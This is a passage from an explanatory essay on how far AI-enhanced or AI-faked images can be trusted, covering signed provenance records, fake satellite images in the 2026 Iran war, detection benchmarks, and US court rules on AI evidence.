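1. The camera or editing program writes a list of facts about the picture, such as the device, the edits and the files it started from.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short number that depends on every byte.
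3. It signs the list and the hash with a private key that nobody else holds.
4. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the list is unaltered and that the picture still gives the same hash.

If someone changes a single pixel, the hash no longer matches. A screenshot is a new file with no record, and many websites discard the record when they recompress an upload. The standard's partial remedy is a watermark that points to a stored copy of the record. Someone with a screenshot can then look up the image's history if the watermark survived.

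A valid signature shows who vouched for the list, but it doesn't show whether the picture is right. If a program enlarges the road pixel, leaves out the vehicle and signs an accurate account of what it did, every check will pass. A missing record also means little, since most existing photographs never had one.

The standard allows, but does not require, an editing program to list the regions it changed. The list is useful for local edits, such as painting over a licence plate, but much less so for a reconstruction. A program that enlarges an image recomputes every pixel, so the list would cover the whole picture. Marking the doubtful cells requires an estimate of uncertainty, which a record could include but signing does not produce.

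### A true label on real evidence

On 24 June 2026 the Vancouver police posted a photograph of drugs and cash that officers had seized around a transit station. On X it carried the label "made with AI". *Vancouver police explain 'made with AI' image of seized drugs, cash* (Steacy, 2026) quotes the department's explanation that it had used software to edit out the names of the accused. The seizures were real, and police reported nine arrests, 114 grams of drugs, $3,000 in cash, a samurai sword and several knives. But one commenter asked whether the police were now faking evidence.

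The label was accurate, but readers still could not tell whether AI had removed a few names or generated the drugs. The label was not the only cause of doubt. People criticised the unlabelled Facebook post just as harshly, partly because it appeared to show $50 notes marked "20", so the software had apparently altered more than the names. The police replaced the picture with the original photograph, cropped to leave the names out. Cropping removes information without adding any, so the police no longer had to explain what AI had changed.

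Labels of this kind are becoming mandatory in the European Union, whose AI Act requires companies that offer generative systems to mark their output so that software can detect it as artificial. The Act exempts systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the input. A company that offers a program for sharpening blurry photographs could claim this exemption, but whether the program qualifies depends on whether the added detail changed what the picture shows, and nobody can tell that from the picture.

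### Fakes of a base that was really damaged

In early March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, the state-linked newspaper Tehran Times posted "before" and "after" satellite images of what it described as an American radar in Qatar destroyed by an Iranian drone. Versions of the fake drew millions of views in several languages, according to *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026).

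DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) describes how investigators used an original image to expose a fake "after" picture. They matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image of a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain, dated 10 February 2025. A row of parked cars was in the same positions in the "after" picture, which was supposedly taken over a year later.

Iran had attacked the base, and genuine images from the satellite companies Planet Labs and Airbus showed damage, though not the damage in the fake. A viewer who learned only that the picture was fake could easily have concluded that the base was unharmed. The statement "AI was used" describes the file, and here it pointed readers towards that false conclusion.

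Only new measurements could settle what had happened, and these were scarce. Many commercial providers limited public access to sharp images during the war to prevent their use in targeting, and DW describes how fabricated images circulated in their place. Planet blocked the release of its Middle East imagery at the request of the Trump administration, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The restriction may have protected people at the base, but it also left the public with fewer genuine images to compare with the fakes.

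Real imagery can help expose fakes quickly when its owner is free to use it. After a militant attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, pictures circulated of the civilian terminal on fire. Chopra reports that the satellite company Vantor checked its own images and helped confirm that the pictures were fake.

### Finding the altered pixels

If no record exists and nobody can obtain the original, software can still search the picture for traces of alteration. In August 2026, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States published a small set of satellite images for testing such software (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*). The set contains 30 authentic images and 30 altered ones, and each altered image has a mask that shows exactly which pixels changed.

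The researchers altered images in three ways, with ten images for each. In the first, they pasted in a random square from another image, between 16 and 256 pixels wide. In the second, they cut out an object, such as a car, a building or a helipad, and placed it by hand in a plausible spot. In the third, a diffusion model painted in an object, such as an aeroplane, copied from a reference picture. They matched the objects' real sizes in metres, since an aeroplane twice its proper length would be easy to spot as fake.

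The preprint contributes a test and reports no results for any detector. Arndt and colleagues recommend using the test to evaluate detectors rather than to train them, because 30 altered images are too few for training. In *Satellite Deepfakes Need More Than a “Real or Fake” Label*, the trade publication Geoawesome explains that the masks matter because a suspicious object may cover a few dozen pixels while more than 99% of the image is authentic.

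Results came in November, with a larger set of 18,410 images. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, scored programs by how well the pixels they marked agreed with the true mask, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If a car covers 24 pixels, a program that marks 19 of them and wrongly marks 5 others scores 0.79. The released version of TruFor, an established program, scored 0.62 on the new images, and 0.80 after further training on images of the same kind. After training on a different set of altered satellite images, it scored only 0.27, so a program that does well on familiar alterations may do poorly on unfamiliar ones.

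The alterations that remained hardest to find were objects copied from elsewhere in the same image and pictures in which the generator had changed one region but also redrawn the rest. The second kind is the closest to an AI reconstruction. When the generator produces the whole picture, traces of generation are everywhere and don't show which part is false.

The larger study also tested five programs that classify whole images as real or fake. On images from unfamiliar cameras and generators, the best was right 82% of the time. Another classed 46% of the real images from unfamiliar sources as fake. An agency that relied on that program after a disaster, when images come from whichever satellites are overhead, could discard nearly half of its real images.

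### What courts ask for

Courts have begun to consider when a jury should see an AI-processed picture. In *State v. Puloka*, a murder case in King County, Washington, the defence offered a phone video that an expert had sharpened with commercial AI software. In March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the sharpened version. Washington courts admit a new scientific technique only if the relevant experts generally accept it, and the judge found that forensic video analysts did not accept this one. He also worried that the software's method was opaque and that arguing about it would become a trial within the trial. The ruling did not exclude the original phone video.

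One trial judge made this decision, and other courts need not follow it. It depended on the state of expert opinion in 2024. A method that analysts had tested and accepted could pass the same legal test.

Federal judges have worked on a general rule for AI evidence since about 2023. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes the gap that worried them. The existing Rule 702 requires a party whose expert witness relies on AI to show that the method is reliable, but it is unclear whether the rule applies when a technician who merely pressed a button presents the output. The proposed Rule 707 would have applied the same standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert.

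After mixed public comments, the committee decided in May 2026 to keep a revised draft for study rather than send the proposal forward. The draft covers evidence produced by "artificial intelligence". It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, and it requires the side offering the evidence to give the other side reasonable notice. The explanatory note suggests asking whether the training data represent the case at hand, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. These are good questions to ask about a reconstruction. For example, training data from quiet countryside would not represent a road after an earthquake. The draft does not expressly require anyone to hand over the original recording, although it would be hard to audit an enhanced video without it.

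A separate draft, Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes. Someone who alleges that AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part" must first produce evidence of it. The other side must then show that the item is more likely than not authentic. This draft is a poor fit for enhanced video, because a lawyer who openly presents a video as enhanced is telling the truth about what it is. The dispute is then about whether the enhancement is reliable, which Rule 707 covers. Neither draft addresses which parts of the picture the camera recorded.

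Neither rule is in force as of December 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether either rule is needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The argument for waiting is that the problem still seems rare. Furman reports that only fifteen respondents to a survey of federal judges had dealt with deepfake issues. But a survey about deepfakes would not count cases in which everybody accepted an enhanced video as a clearer copy.

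The states have not agreed on a solution either, according to an abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Bellin thinks that existing rules are mostly sufficient and that the gap concerns non-expert witnesses.

### Raw data in hospitals, stated confidence in intelligence

Hospitals store scans in a common format, DICOM, in which each image carries a tag marking it as "original" or "derived". The tag shows whether an image was computed from scanner data or from other images, so an MRI image that a neural network fills in from a quarter of k-space can still count as original. DICOM can store raw scanner data but does not require hospitals to keep it, and scanners commonly discard k-space after a short time. Once it is gone, nobody can run a different reconstruction to check whether a doubtful spot persists.

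Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015, requires American intelligence analysts to explain the uncertainty in their judgments and gives a scale of words for probabilities. "Almost no chance" covers 1% to 5%, "very unlikely" 5% to 20%, and "unlikely" 20% to 45%. The vehicle by the gate, at 20%, falls on the border between "very unlikely" and "unlikely". A crew told that a vehicle is "very unlikely" might well land, though every probability in that band is at or above the crew's 5% limit. The scale applies to judgments in words, so an analyst could follow it in the text of a briefing and still put a sharp picture of an empty road beside that text.

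### Originals that nobody can read, see or wait for

People who work with images can fairly object to demands for the original because it is often unreadable, which is why someone enhanced it. The frame from Minneapolis was too blurry to show what Alex Pretti was holding, and people can't interpret a table of k-space values by looking at it. Often the original is also secret, or a company withholds it, as in the Gulf, and a crew short of fuel has no time to study it.

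Even if the original recording is unreadable, a checker can run each possible scene through the forward model and compare the result with the recording. As the earlier arithmetic showed, the road pixel cannot support the claim "road clear", but it can be used to rule out a pale vehicle drawn on unchanged tarmac. Analysts can run these checks before the crew takes off and pass on only the conclusion.

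Secrecy is harder to get around. An agency can let a cleared analyst compare the picture with the original and sign a statement of what they found, but the public then has to trust the agency. After Bahrain, Planet's customers could not make even that comparison for images the company had not released.

If the crew already has a correct estimate of a 20% chance that a vehicle is on the road, the stored pixel adds nothing, because the estimate already includes all the information in the pixel. A new look at the road can still help. Without it, the crew's best choice is to divert, with a loss of 1. If the crew first flies past the gate, sees for certain whether a vehicle is there, and diverts only if so, the expected loss is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, plus the loss from the extra fuel and delay. The pass is worth making if that extra loss is below 0.8. On a road with a 2% chance of a vehicle, where the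 crew would otherwise land with an expected loss of 0.4, the extra loss must be below 0.38.
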